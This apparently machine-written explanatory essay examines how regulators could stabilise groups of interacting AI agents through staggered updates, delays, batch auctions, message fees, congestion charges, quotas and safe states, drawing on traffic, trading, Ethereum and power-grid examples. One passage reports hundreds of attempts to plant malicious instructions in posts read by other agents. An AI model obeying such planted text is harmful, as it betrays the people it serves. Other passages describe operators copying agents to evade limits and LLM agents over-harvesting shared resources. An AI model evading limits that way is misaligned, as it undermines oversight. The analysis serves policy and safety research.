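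Finally, the rule has to specify how agents return to their newer strategies. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish "unlatched" systems, which return control to the main controller as soon as the state is safe, from "latched" ones, which wait until a specified condition is met. An unlatched system can switch back and forth between the main controller and the fallback. In the study by Mehmood and colleagues, robots avoid this by returning to their main controller only when they are far enough from danger that they won't need the fallback again for a set number of time steps. In a simulation of a small power grid, the same method kept voltages within their limits, but each switch caused a sudden change in voltage.

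Distance from danger is a reasonable test for a robot that has avoided a collision, but a less reasonable one for a group whose own strategies caused the danger. If the booking agents went back to immediate retries as soon as the server recovered, they would overload it again. Before the agents resume the new strategy, their operators should have to change it or the conditions that made it harmful, and then test it with the versions the other agents are running at that time.

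## Should agents update and act together, in turn or more slowly?

Agents that have to understand one another are safer if they update together, while agents that compete for the same road, wire or buyer are usually safer if they update a few at a time. The February 2025 proposal leaves the choice open. Slowing updates can stabilise either group but also delays repairs.

### Why the timing question has two answers

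The argument for updating agents on a common date is that it keeps them compatible. The two robots in the corridor lost most of their deliveries when one kept left and the other kept right, although either convention would have worked if both had followed it. Reid and colleagues describe a less visible mismatch between companies. Two agents may exchange messages with a "deadline" field that the sender and receiver interpret differently. Each acts on its own interpretation, so no error message appears. If one company changes the field's meaning on Monday and its partner follows on Friday, their agents could spend four days agreeing to deliveries that will arrive late.

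A common date for updates also makes testing more useful. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations test their agents together in a shared environment, because no single company can examine the whole system. The results stay relevant for longer if everyone keeps the tested versions until the next agreed date.

The argument against a common date is that agents that change together can overreact together, as the chargers did when they all moved to midnight. In a separate passage, the 2025 report lists gradual deployment of model updates as one protection against failures that many agents share.

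These arguments mostly concern different parts of an agent. Compatibility depends on message formats and conventions, while a joint swing comes from strategies that respond to the same signal. A regulator could therefore set one date for all agents to adopt a new message format and still stagger changes to their strategies.

### Taking turns in a two-player game

The order of updates can matter even with two agents. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) studies zero-sum games, in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. In the simplest example, the first agent chooses a number x, the second chooses a number y, and the second pays the first xy. If xy is negative, the first pays the second instead. The equilibrium is x = 0 and y = 0, where neither agent can gain by changing its number alone.

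Each agent learns by moving its number in the direction that would have paid better in the previous round. The step size η determines how far it moves. If both agents update at once, x becomes x + ηy and y becomes y − ηx. Their squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², then becomes

(x + ηy)² + (y − ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

The distance therefore grows every round, however small the steps are. If the agents take turns, the second responds to the first one's new number, and the quantity x² + y² + ηxy never changes. This keeps both numbers within a fixed range as long as η is below 2.

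The table starts both versions at x = 10 and y = 0, with η = 0.5.

| Round | Distance from equilibrium, updating together | Distance from equilibrium, taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 15.6 | 9.5 |
| 6 | 19.5 | 9.7 |
| 8 | 24.4 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 30.5 | 9.8 |

When the agents take turns, they circle the equilibrium indefinitely, at a distance between about 8.9 and 11.5. This is still unsuitable for a system that needs them to reach equilibrium, but engineers can plan for a swing of known size more easily than for one that keeps growing.

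When both agents update at once, smaller steps slow their movement away from equilibrium but don't stop it. With η = 0.5, their distance from equilibrium doubles in about six rounds, and with η = 0.05 it doubles in about 555. Bailey and colleagues cite an earlier proof that such agents move away from equilibrium even if their steps differ or shrink over time. In the two-road model, by contrast, a lower learning rate was enough to stabilise the traffic. Limiting the size of updates may therefore work for agents that crowd a shared resource but fail for agents with directly opposed interests.

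Bailey and colleagues also prove that an agent that takes turns has bounded "regret". This means that the gap between what the agent earned and what it would have earned by sticking to one strategy never exceeds a fixed amount, however the opponent behaves. An agent might therefore lose little by accepting a rule that made it wait.

*On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) has players update in turn and automatically limits their updates. Its algorithm keeps a running total of error terms and halves both players' step size whenever the total passes a set bound. The step size never increases. The algorithm returns the average of all the strategies played, so the strategies themselves may still be oscillating when it stops.

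Updating strictly in turn is impractical for large groups. If 1,000 agents took turns updating, one per night, each would wait almost three years between updates. A workable rule would have to let part of the group update at a time.

### Updating part of the traffic each night

The two-road model gives a rough idea of how large that part could be. Suppose that only a share p of the navigation agents update each night, and the rest keep their old probabilities. The correction shrinks in proportion, so the slope, which shows how much of one morning's error remains the next morning, becomes

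1 − p·a·b(1 − b).

On the busy roads with 250,000 cars, a is 10 and b is one half, so the slope is 1 − 2.5p and the traffic settles if p is below 0.8. This simplified illustration holds only for small imbalances and assumes that each updating agent reacts to the latest morning's delays.

| Share updating each night | Slope | What happens to a small imbalance | Mornings until it falls to a tenth |
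|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −1.5 | It grows | Never |
| 80% | −1 | It stays on the threshold | Never |
| 60% | −0.5 | It overshoots, then fades | 4 |
| 40% | 0 | It disappears almost at once | 1 |
| 20% | 0.5 | It halves each morning | 4 |
| 5% | 0.875 | It shrinks slowly | 18 |

Staggering can therefore stabilise traffic without removing cars or slowing any agent's learning rule. But the best share is in the middle. At 5%, traffic is very stable but takes two and a half weeks to correct an imbalance that the 40% group would correct overnight. The best share also depends on how strongly the agents react, which a regulator would have to measure and which changes as traffic grows.

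### Limits on the size and frequency of updates

Limiting how often agents update can backfire if the size of each update isn't limited too. On the quieter roads with 150,000 cars, traffic settles when everyone updates nightly. If a regulator allowed updates only every second night, each agent might save up two days of delays and react to both at once. Its correction would then double, changing the slope from −0.5 to −2, and traffic would swing more widely with each update instead of settling. AI developers could have a similar problem, since a company that retrained its model less often would probably use all the data it had collected in the meantime.

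Suppose instead that, on the roads with 250,000 cars, a cap prevents each agent from changing its probability of taking route one by more than five percentage points a night. The agents still overreact, but the cap limits each correction. Traffic ends up swinging within a band five points wide, for example between 47.5% and 52.5%, which would be good enough for most roads. Without the cap, it would swing between about 14.5% and 85.5%.

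The cap is a disadvantage when agents need to change quickly. If roadworks meant that 30% of the traffic had to move to the other road, the agents would need at least six nights. The cap applies to every change, so it slows correct reactions as well as overreactions.

Attacks make delaying updates even more harmful. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, which counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant malicious instructions in posts that other agents would read. An agent that may update only once a month could remain vulnerable to a known attack for weeks. Any limit on updates would therefore need an exception for urgent security fixes, and a way to stop companies from using the exception for other updates.

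### Aviation, car chargers and software releases

Aviation authorities and airlines synchronise their updates. The authorities publish planned changes to routes, radio aids and landing procedures in advance, and bring them into effect on common dates 28 days apart. Airlines load the new navigation data into their aircraft by each date. If a pilot followed last month's approach while the controller worked from this month's, each could misjudge where the aircraft was about to go.

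This suits aviation because the data describe a shared map, and an aircraft gains nothing by using a different one. Authorities can also issue separate notices of urgent changes between the regular dates. The arrangement is less useful for deciding when competing agents should change their strategies. If navigation agents in cars all updated on the same date every 28 days, their maps would stay consistent, but each update could also cause a new traffic jam.

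Britain's rule for car chargers spreads out their start times. If 300,000 chargers, each drawing 7 kilowatts, all started at midnight, demand would jump by 2,100 megawatts at once. If each waited for a random time of up to 600 seconds, about 500 would switch on every second and demand would rise by 3.5 megawatts a second, giving the grid operator ten minutes to bring in more supply. At 12:10am, though, demand would still be 2,100 megawatts higher. Random delays work against sudden jumps but do much less to prevent an excessive total.

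Software companies often stage their releases by installing a new version on a small fraction of machines and looking for faults before extending it to the rest. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers' Windows computers without staging the release. Millions of computers crashed, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the file the same day, but many crashed machines could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

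The file was part of a rapid update that helped the software recognise new threats. Customers could choose to run an older version of the main program, but this choice did not cover such files. A limit on updates would need an exception for urgent fixes, and this case shows the danger of that exception. Even an urgent fix could go to 1% of machines for an hour first, although attackers could use that hour to exploit the other 99%.

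When agents affect one another, staging may also fail to reveal a strategy that destabilises the group until most of the group has it. A file that crashes computers, by contrast, will crash the first thousand it reaches. Suppose the 250,000 cars use the slower learning rate, which gives a slope of −0.5, and the manufacturer begins to install the faster one. The traffic still settles when 1%, 10% or 25% of the cars have the new version, and becomes unstable only once the share passes 50%.

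Anyone who measured how quickly disturbances fade would still get a warning in the early stages. A small imbalance falls to a tenth of its size in four mornings when no cars are updated, but takes about eight when 25% are. A regulator who required companies to report this speed, as well as whether disturbances fade, could halt the release before it reached the threshold.

### Batch auctions and speed bumps

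Markets also have rules about when actions take effect. Most exchanges process orders continuously, in the order they arrive. Suppose a seller has offered a share at $10.01 and news then makes it worth $10.10. A trader whose order reaches the exchange a millionth of a second before the seller's cancellation can buy the share for nine cents less than it is worth. Traders therefore have reason to spend heavily on tiny gains in speed.

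Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions as a remedy in 2015. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, then matches them all at one price. In the example, the seller would normally have time to cancel. If the seller did not, several buyers who had seen the same news would bid against each other, and the price would rise towards $10.10. Being a millionth of a second faster would matter only if the news arrived in the last millionth of a second of the interval, or about one time in 100,000.

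A batch auction makes everyone act together, which can be safe because it matches buyers with sellers, so their orders offset one another. Cars that all start charging at midnight have nothing to offset their demand, so they cause the surge that the charger rule prevents. An auction has the same problem when nearly everyone in it is selling.

A speed bump is a small delay that an exchange adds to incoming orders. The US exchange IEX holds orders for 350 millionths of a second, which lets it update certain prices before a fast trader can exploit them. Other exchanges have delayed only the orders that would trade immediately, so that the people offering to trade have time to withdraw their offers. This protects them from trading at outdated prices, but an investor may see an offer disappear while an order is on its way.

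The evidence that these races make trading more expensive is stronger than the evidence that a new market design would help. In 2022, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill published a study of races on the London Stock Exchange, using records that included the losers' failed orders. They estimated that eliminating the races would make trading cheaper, but London did not change its design, so this is a calculation of what a new design could save. Taiwan's stock exchange did change its design in March 2020, but in the opposite direction, from auctions every few seconds to continuous trading. The Covid-19 crash happened the same month, so a simple comparison of trading before and after cannot isolate the effect of the switch. Results from an exchange that adds a speed bump are also hard to extend to a whole market, because traders can send their orders elsewhere.

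Batch designs have also spread beyond share trading. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of market design, reports that blockchains have reused a batch architecture similar to the one Budish and colleagues proposed. It also reports that AI agents now have common protocols for using tools, making payments and proving their identity, but that none of these allocates scarce resources. If thousands of agents want the same delivery slot, there still has to be a rule for whose request counts first.

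Agents would adapt to whichever rule a regulator chose. *Fundamental market design as a layer of AI-agent alignment* (2026) warns that, depending on the rules, agents may learn to race for speed, delay strategically or withdraw from trading. In a batch auction with visible orders, for example, an agent could wait until the last moment to see the others' orders. If many agents did this, they would be racing again, now towards the end of each interval. Hiding the orders or ending the interval at a random moment would make waiting less useful.

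### How far apart AI traders would have to act

Language-model agents can be so slow that a speed bump of one-thousandth of a second would make no practical difference. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a popular open-source trading system needed over four minutes for one decision, even in its fastest configuration. The study also simulates what happens when decisions are minutes apart.

The standard version staggers the agents' decisions over 240 seconds, but this did not prevent crashes. When 400 agents copied the measured decisions of a DeepSeek model, a fake headline caused a crash (a fall of at least 5%) in every run. Their sell orders all arrived within those four minutes, faster than other traders could absorb them.

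When each agent instead had its own cycle of between 60 and 600 seconds, the headline caused a crash in only 13% of runs with 400 agents. Varying the software helped much less than varying the timing. With 400 agents on the standard cycle, a mixture of three models, all of which tended to sell on the headline, still crashed the market every time. But with 600 agents on varied cycles, 97% of runs crashed. Spreading out decisions allowed more agents to trade before crashes became common, but there was still a limit.

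Spreading sales over a longer window reduces how far the price must fall. In the earlier example, the price would have to fall by about $5.30 for the market to absorb 340 agents' sales over 240 seconds, but by only about $2.10 over 600 seconds. A regulator staggering such agents would have to set the window by how fast the market can absorb their orders, and a window that suited a heavily traded share could be far too short for a thinly traded one.

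Faster agents made the price fall further. The table shows the average fall when someone else sold a large block of shares and 400 of the same agents reacted to the falling price.

| | Smaller block of shares | Larger block of shares |
|---|---|---|
| No AI agents | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents decide every 240 seconds | 6.6% | 17.3% |
| Agents decide every 120 seconds | 13.6% | 24.6% |
| Agents decide every 60 seconds | 24.2% | 35.9% |

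As with the simulated bank depositors, a limit on learning updates would not help here, but a minimum time between decisions could. The figures come from 30 runs per setting in a simulated market for one thinly traded share, and they would be smaller if more investors were ready to buy. Even so, the results suggest that the slowness of today's models provides some accidental protection, which could disappear as models get faster.

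### Mandatory delays for AI agents

In August 2026, Reid and colleagues proposed a mandatory delay, which they expect to slow feedback loops and give companies, regulators and other agents more time to respond. They do not specify its length or report testing it.

A delay that is the same for everyone may only postpone the problem. If the 340 agents' orders all took effect ten minutes later, they would still arrive within a four-minute window and push the price down by as much. The delay would help if the company denied the headline in those ten minutes and the agents cancelled their orders. A random delay, like the one for car chargers, would also help by spreading the orders out.

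In some systems, a fixed delay could create instability. On the quieter roads with 150,000 cars, traffic settles when each night's decisions take effect the next morning. If a rule delayed them by one more morning, the agents would still see the old imbalance and order a second correction before the first took effect. In the two-road model, the extra day halves how strongly agents can react before traffic becomes unstable, and a small imbalance then grows by an average of about 22% each morning. The shopping agents that move from one cheap seller to the next could overshoot for the same reason if their orders took effect long after they saw the price.

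An agent could avoid this by taking its pending actions into account, which the simple agents in the model do not do. A regulator could require agents to do so and test whether they do it correctly. Without that safeguard, a mandatory delay is safest for one-off decisions, such as a large purchase, and riskier where agents keep adjusting to each other's last move.

Reid and colleagues propose a related measure, the clearance period, for one-off decisions. Two agents agree on a deal, but it becomes final only after a cooling-off period in which the people they represent can intervene. In their example, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 and, midway through several days of negotiation, cuts the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a deal above the new limit. With a clearance period, someone at the company could still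 cancel the deal.

The length of a clearance period depends on how fast people can review deals, while a delay meant to break up a surge depends on how fast the market can absorb orders, so one length is unlikely to suit both. A free right to cancel also invites abuse, because an agent could reserve goods from ten sellers, wait to see whose price fell and cancel the other nine. If thousands of agents did this, the cancellations could arrive together and cause another surge.

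## How can the number and frequency of interactions be limited?

A regulator can cap the number of agents, limit how often they send messages, ration a shared resource or charge for using it. A charge on Oslo's stock exchange reduced excessive messages with little harm to trading, while a fee in Canada made trading more expensive. A charge that rises and falls with traffic can also cause the swings it is meant to prevent.

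### Caps, throttles, quotas and prices

In the earlier example of a server through which agents book delivery slots, a cap might admit at most 1,000 agents. A throttle might limit each agent to one request a minute. A quota might limit each agent to 20 slots a day, however many requests it sends. A price might add a cent to the cost of each request and leave each agent to decide how many are worth sending.

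| Limit | What the regulator has to know | How an operator can evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on participants | How many agents are active, and how many the system can bear | Use one agent to act for many customers |
| Throttle on messages | Who sent each message | Split one agent into many, or put more into each message |
| Quota of a shared resource | The total supply, and how much each agent uses | Split one agent into many |
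| Price per action | How much harm one more action does to others | Move to a system that doesn't charge |

An operator can easily get around a per-agent limit by splitting requests among copies of an agent, because copying software costs almost nothing. If each agent may send 60 requests an hour, an operator with ten copies can send 600. The regulator could apply the limit to the owner instead, but would then need to know who owns each agent. A flat price per request is harder to evade by splitting, since 600 requests cost the same whether they come from one agent or ten. It loses this advantage if each agent gets a free allowance or if the price per request rises with an agent's use.

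A cap on the number of agents encourages operators to merge them. One program that steers 1,000 cars counts as one agent but affects traffic as much as 1,000 separate ones. Hammond and colleagues propose limiting "the number of agents", but in the two-road model stability depends on the number of cars, so a cap on navigation programs could do nothing to prevent instability.

A regulator that sets a quota knows how much agents will use but not how much the restriction will cost them. If it sets a price instead, it knows the cost of each extra action but not how many actions agents will take. A quantity limit is therefore safer when exceeding the limit would be disastrous, as it would be on a power line.

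### Pigou's two roads

The usual argument for a congestion charge comes from the economist Arthur Pigou, who wrote in 1920 about two roads between the same places. In the standard modern version, the first road always takes one hour. The second takes x hours, where x is the share of all traffic on it. The second road is never slower than the first, so everyone takes it and every journey lasts an hour.

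If half the drivers moved to the first road, they would still take an hour, but the other half would take only 30 minutes. The average delay would fall from an hour to 45 minutes. But no driver has a reason to move, because only the drivers who stay would benefit.

The average delay is

x·x + (1 − x)·1 = 1 − x + x²,

which is smallest when x = 0.5. A charge on the second road worth half an hour of a driver's time produces this split. Using that road then costs the equivalent of x + 0.5 hours, which equals the one hour on the first road when x = 0.5. The charge also matches the delay that one more driver would impose on everyone else using the second road.

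Each driver still loses the equivalent of an hour, either all in time or half in time and half in money. Drivers therefore benefit only if they get the money back in some form, such as lower taxes or better buses.

The charge corrects overuse, which is different from instability. Before the charge, traffic in Pigou's example is steady because everyone takes the same road every day, but they waste time on it. On the two identical roads with 250,000 cars, the agents keep overshooting an even split. That split would already give the lowest average delay, so there is no overuse for a charge to correct.

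### Charges that follow the load

Suppose a regulator followed Pigou's reasoning anyway and charged drivers on the identical roads for the delay they cause others. On these roads, that delay equals the driver's own delay, so the charge doubles the cost of using each road. It also doubles the difference in cost between the roads whenever traffic is uneven.

With 150,000 cars and no charge, a is 6 and the traffic settles. The charge raises a to 12, above the threshold of 8, and changes the slope from −0.5 to −2, so a small imbalance doubles and switches routes each morning. If route one starts with 60% of the traffic, its share on the next three mornings is 31%, 81% and 9%. The share eventually alternates between about 7% and 93%.

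The charge might also persuade some people to stay at home. To stop the swing, it would have to cut the number of cars by more than a third, to below 100,000. This is only an illustration, and it assumes that navigation agents react to a charge worth one minute exactly as they would to a minute of delay. People who pay little attention to the charge would overreact less.

A fixed charge avoids the problem. If the charge is the same on both roads every day, it does not affect the choice between them, and a stays the same for any given number of cars. The charge can still help by reducing traffic. With 210,000 cars, a is 8.4 and the traffic swings. If the charge persuaded a tenth of the drivers to stay at home, 189,000 cars would remain, a would fall to about 7.6, and the traffic would settle.

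A regulator could also adjust the charge slowly. A charge based on the previous month's average load would hardly change from one morning to the next, even during a swing, so agents would have little extra to react to. But it would also respond slowly to a sudden increase in traffic.

### Ethereum's automatic fee

Ethereum, a blockchain, has used a charge that follows the load since 2021. It is a shared record that many computers maintain by adding transactions in batches called blocks. Each block has a maximum size, and the fee rule, known as EIP-1559, aims to fill blocks halfway on average. Every user whose transaction enters a block pays a base fee, which changes after each block:

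new fee = old fee × (1 + 0.125 × (block size − target) / target).

A full block is twice the target, so it raises the fee by 12.5%. An empty block lowers it by 12.5%.

Before the rule took effect, Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market*, showed how it could fail even when demand was constant. In their example, a block holds 1,000 transactions and the target is 500. Before each block, 3,000 users arrive, with the maximum fees they will pay spread evenly between 200 and 230. A fee of 225 would attract exactly 500 users. The table shows what happens if the fee starts at 210.

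| Block | Fee | Transactions in the block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210.0 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 236.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 206.7 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 232.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 203.5 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 228.9 | 107 |

Only fees between 220 and 230 produce a partly filled block, and a full step of 12.5% skips that range. The users are so similar that almost any fee is either low enough to fill the block or too high for everyone.

Leonardos and colleagues prove that for any step size, some spread of valuations makes the fee chaotic. Larger steps, heavier demand and more similar users increase the risk of chaos. When the number of users equals the maximum block size, their formula guarantees that the fee will settle if valuations are spread evenly over a range of at least 14% of the middle value. AI agents built on the same model might value a resource within a narrower range, but nobody should assume this without measuring it.

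The fee keeps average use close to the target. Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues (2022) prove in *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets* that even if the fee never settles, the average block exceeds the target by at most about 6%. This excess occurs because a 12.5% rise followed by a 12.5% fall leaves the fee 1.6% lower. If every block were either full or empty, about 53% would have to be full for the fee to return to where it started.

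Blocks were 2.9% above the target at first, and 2.0% above it after Ethereum changed how it produces blocks in 2022. The 2022 paper also cites research confirming that full and empty blocks alternate in practice. The rule therefore limits total use well but does a poor job of keeping it steady. This is tolerable for a network whose computers can process a full block, but a power line that is overloaded every other minute is unsafe even if its average load is right.

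### New York's fixed charge

New York City has charged drivers to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street since 5 January 2025. The charge for most cars is $9 once a day at peak times and $2.25 overnight. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the scheme, reported that about 11% fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year than it would have expected without the charge. That estimate depends on traffic counts from earlier years because there is no equivalent area without a charge to use as a comparison.

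The result is good evidence that a price can reduce the number of participants without a formal cap. The charge follows a published timetable and does not react to that day's traffic, so it avoids the feedback that destabilised the two-road model. But Manhattan's traffic was congested and did not swing from day to day, so the New York result does not show whether a charge can stop a swing. The charge also does little to limit how much people drive inside the zone, because they pay once a day for a private car however far they drive it.

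Prices may limit AI agents less smoothly than they limit drivers. Drivers differ widely in how much they value a trip into Manhattan, so a $9 charge deters only some of them. If 1,000 similar agents each valued access to a service at between $8.90 and $9.10, raising the fee from $8.80 to $9.20 would cut the number using it from 1,000 to zero.

### Message fees in Canada, Italy and Oslo

Stock markets have tried charging traders for the messages they send to place, change or cancel orders. A high-frequency trader may send hundreds of orders for each trade it completes, then change or cancel most of them. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2018), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, compare this with road congestion, because the exchange has to buy computing capacity to handle the messages and other traders share the cost. Canada, Italy and Norway's Oslo exchange introduced charges in 2012.

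| | Canada | Italy | Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 April 2012 | 2 April 2012 | September 2012 |
| What traders paid for | Every order, change, cancellation and trade | Orders beyond 100 for each trade | Orders beyond 70 for each trade, not counting those that lasted over a second or improved the price |
| Counting period | A month | A day | A month |
| Effect on messages | Fell by about 30% | Fell | Fell among the heaviest users |
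| Effect on trading | Higher costs | Disputed | Little change |

Canada's fee was only about 0.022 cents per message in April 2012, according to *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013). An exchange typically paid a trader more than 60 cents for a completed order of 200 shares, enough to cover the fee on nearly 3,000 messages. Even so, the number of messages fell by about 30% between March and April. *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019) found a fall of about 20% among high-frequency traders.

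Malinova and colleagues think uncertainty made the reaction stronger. After each month ended, the regulator divided its surveillance costs among firms according to their share of trades and messages, so a firm had to forecast activity in about 4,000 securities to predict its bill. If the costs to be shared stayed the same, each message was cheapest in the busiest months, whereas a congestion charge would make it most expensive then.

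The spread, the gap between buyers' and sellers' best prices, widened by 9%. Market makers who revise their offers less often risk trading at outdated prices when news arrives, so they widen the spread to cover that risk. The 2013 draft found no increase in what small investors paid when they traded immediately. A later version, *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?*, reports that the market-wide spread widened by 13% and that small investors paid spreads 9% larger. Both versions found that the fee made the market more expensive overall, but they differ on whether small investors paid more.

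In Italy, the fee started at €0.01 for each excess order on the main share market and rose to €0.02 for firms that sent five to ten times the permitted number, according to The Trade, a financial news site. In *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, Friederich and Payne (2015) compared Italian shares with others across Europe. After the fee took effect, the number of Italian shares on offer near the current price collapsed, and trades moved prices further. The total on offer across all exchanges also fell, so activity had not just shifted to competing exchanges.

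Jørgensen and colleagues attribute a 15% rise in spreads to this Italian research, but the accepted version by Friederich and Payne reports no change in spreads. Capelle-Blancard (2017) disagrees more broadly, finding in *Curbing the growth of stock trading?* that neither the fee nor Italy's 2013 tax on share transactions had a meaningful impact. The euro crisis also put Italy under particular strain in 2012, and comparing Italian shares with other European shares may not fully remove its effect. The Italian evidence is therefore much less clear than the Canadian evidence.

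Oslo's exchange also wanted fewer messages, but tried not to discourage useful ones. Its limit didn't count orders that stayed open for more than a second, which give other people a real chance to trade, or orders that improved the best available price, which make trading cheaper. In May 2012, some firms had sent more than 1,000 orders per trade in a particular share. By September their ratios were much lower, but spreads, volatility and the number of shares on offer had hardly changed.

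Jørgensen and colleagues credit these exemptions for the better result. Their explanation is plausible but cannot be proven from three markets. Oslo also shortened its continuous trading day by an hour that September, which makes comparisons with earlier months harder.

The counting period probably mattered too. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 trades a day for 20 days. It sends 40,000 orders on each of 19 calm days and 150,000 on one turbulent day, when it has to keep revising its offers. Under a daily limit of 100 orders per trade, with a charge of €0.01 per excess order, it would pay €500 for the turbulent day. Over the month, however, it sends only 45.5 orders per trade, well within Oslo's limit of 70. A daily limit therefore penalises market makers when other traders most need them to stay in the market.

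The EU order-to-trade rule that took effect in January 2018 requires trading venues to limit the ratio of unexecuted orders to transactions, by number and by volume. Each venue sets its own maximum, which allows for differences between markets, but one exchange's limit can be much stricter than another's under the same law.

None of these studies tests whether message limits prevent crashes. The results from Canada and Italy suggest that limits could make crashes more likely if they drive away market makers, because fewer buyers would be left to absorb a sudden sale. In the flash crash of 2010, there were plenty of messages and trades but very few buyers left.

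### Taxes and throttles for AI agents

The main reason to limit messages between AI agents is that another attempt takes an agent almost no effort. Tomašev and colleagues expect this to encourage spam, endless haggling and constant requests for updates, so they propose a small tax on interactions. They acknowledge that the tax would have risks and disadvantages, and they don't suggest a rate.

The two booking agents each gain by retrying immediately, whatever the other does. A charge for immediate retries could solve this problem. Suppose the charge is equivalent to 2.5 bookings an hour. If the other agent waits, retrying immediately earns 5.5 bookings after the charge, down from eight and less than the six from waiting. If the other agent retries, it earns 0.5, down from three and less than the one from waiting.

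Waiting is then better whatever the other agent does, so both would wait and neither would pay the charge. A throttle of one request a minute would achieve the same result more simply, as long as neither operator could copy its agent. Tomašev and colleagues would watch for copying, since one of their possible triggers for quarantine and strict quotas is how quickly an agent creates new agents.

Taxes and throttles do little to prevent harm that agents can cause with one action each. The agents that sold on the fake headline each needed only one order, and the depositors in the simulated bank run only one withdrawal. A tax of a hundredth of a cent per message would have been trivial for all of them, and none would have reached a limit of one message a minute. A charge based on transaction size would suit these cases better, but it would also tax useful trades.

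A flat tax on messages could also discourage the checks that keep agents safe. An agent that confirmed a headline with a second source before selling would pay more than one that sold at once. During an enforced pause, a tax on cancellations would penalise agents for withdrawing mistaken orders. One solution, as with Oslo's exemptions, is to decide which messages help other participants and leave those untaxed. But any exemption gives operators a reason to disguise other messages as exempt ones.

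Tomašev and colleagues also propose charging agents for cluttering a database that many agents search. An agent would pay a high fee to add text that was 95% redundant with existing entries, and a low fee to add new information that others could verify. The fee would reflect how much the addition made everyone else's searches slower and less accurate. However, an independent confirmation of a report closely resembles a duplicate, so a fee based on a simple measure of similarity could penalise the second source that an agent needs to recognise a fake headline. An operator could also avoid the fee by rewording its spam. Tomašev and colleagues accept that redundancy is sometimes desirable and that different problems would need different measures.

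The owner of a booking server can throttle requests to it. In the open settings that Reid and colleagues describe, however, every server could enforce its own limit without anyone controlling the total number of requests across all servers.

### Quotas for shared resources

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues published GovSim, a simulation that tests whether language-model agents can share a resource without exhausting it. In one version, five agents fish in a lake. Each month they decide how much to catch, then discuss the results. The remaining fish double before the next month, up to the lake's limit of 100 tonnes. Most models exhausted the resource, and the best one preserved it in only slightly more than half of its runs.

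The agents could have taken ten tonnes each every month indefinitely, because their combined catch of 50 tonnes would leave 50, which would double back to 100. If each took 12 tonnes, a fifth more, the lake would fall to 40 tonnes and recover to 80 in the first month, then fall to 20 and recover to 40 in the second. In the third month, the agents would try to take 60 tonnes and empty the lake.

The models did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone behaved the same way, and worse when they could not talk to each other. The survival rates are weak evidence about current models because the study used models from early 2024. But better reasoning alone may not solve the problem. In 2025, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested models in a game where everyone benefits from contributions to a common fund. Models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's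 o1 series, often relied on others' contributions and gave less than some ordinary models.

A compulsory quota would not require the agents to be willing to cooperate, but it would rely on the regulator's estimate of how much the resource can bear. Suppose the regulator allows ten tonnes per agent because it believes the fish stock doubles each month, when it grows by a factor of only 1.8. If every agent takes its full quota, the stock before each catch falls from 100 tonnes to 90, then 72, then about 40. The agents empty the lake in the fourth month while staying within their quotas.

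A quota of half the current stock, shared equally, would leave more room for error. The stock would fall by only 10% a month, giving the regulator time to notice the mistake and lower the quota. The owner of a shared server could similarly ration the capacity available each hour instead of promising every agent a fixed amount. An operator with ten copies of its agent would still receive ten shares, unless the owner could tell that the copies belonged to the same operator.

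## When is stopping itself dangerous?

Throttles and quotas leave agents running, but a pause stops them, which can do more harm than the behaviour it interrupts. A share market can close for 15 minutes because most investors lose little by waiting. But people depend continuously on a power grid, a busy road or a hospital, so a regulator can't simply shut these down while someone looks for the fault.

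### Safe states and reduced operation

A safe state is one in which a system can remain without causing harm. For a factory robot, this usually means standing still with the power off. A fail-safe system goes to a safe state when a fault occurs. A fail-operational system has to keep working after a fault, though it may do less. For example, a hospital that loses mains power can postpone routine operations, but its generators must keep the ventilators running.

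Whether stopping is safe also depends on where an agent stops, for how long, and how many others stop with it. A driverless car can wait in a parking bay but not on a railway crossing. An agent that orders a hospital's medicines could stop for an hour without anyone noticing, but patients might miss doses if it stopped for a week. A hundred stationary cars can keep an ambulance from reaching a patient, even though one would only be a nuisance.

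| System | If everything stops at once | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Share market | Investors wait to trade | Close for a few minutes |
| Power grid | Everyone loses power, and restarting takes hours | Cut some supply or demand and keep the rest in balance |
| Driverless cars | They block the road | Leave the traffic, then park |
| Aircraft | Those in flight cannot stop | Land them, and hold the others at their gates |
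| Hospital | Patients who rely on machines may die | Postpone whatever can wait |

### The 50.2 Hz problem

Germany's solar panels had an automatic stop that made sense for each panel but was dangerous for the grid. Electricity on European grids alternates at about 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz). The frequency rises when power plants produce more than customers use, and falls when they produce less. Döring, of the consultancy Ecofys, explains that rules introduced in 2005 and 2006 required plants on low-voltage networks to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. Each plant that switched off would help reduce the excess power.

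Solar power was negligible at the time, but panels later spread to hundreds of thousands of sites, and many of their inverters, the devices that connect them to the grid, had the same cut-off. According to the German economics ministry's page *Grid-related ancillary services*, the capacity at risk grew to match that of about 9 to 13 large power plants. Europe's shared reserve could cover a loss of only 3 gigawatts (GW).

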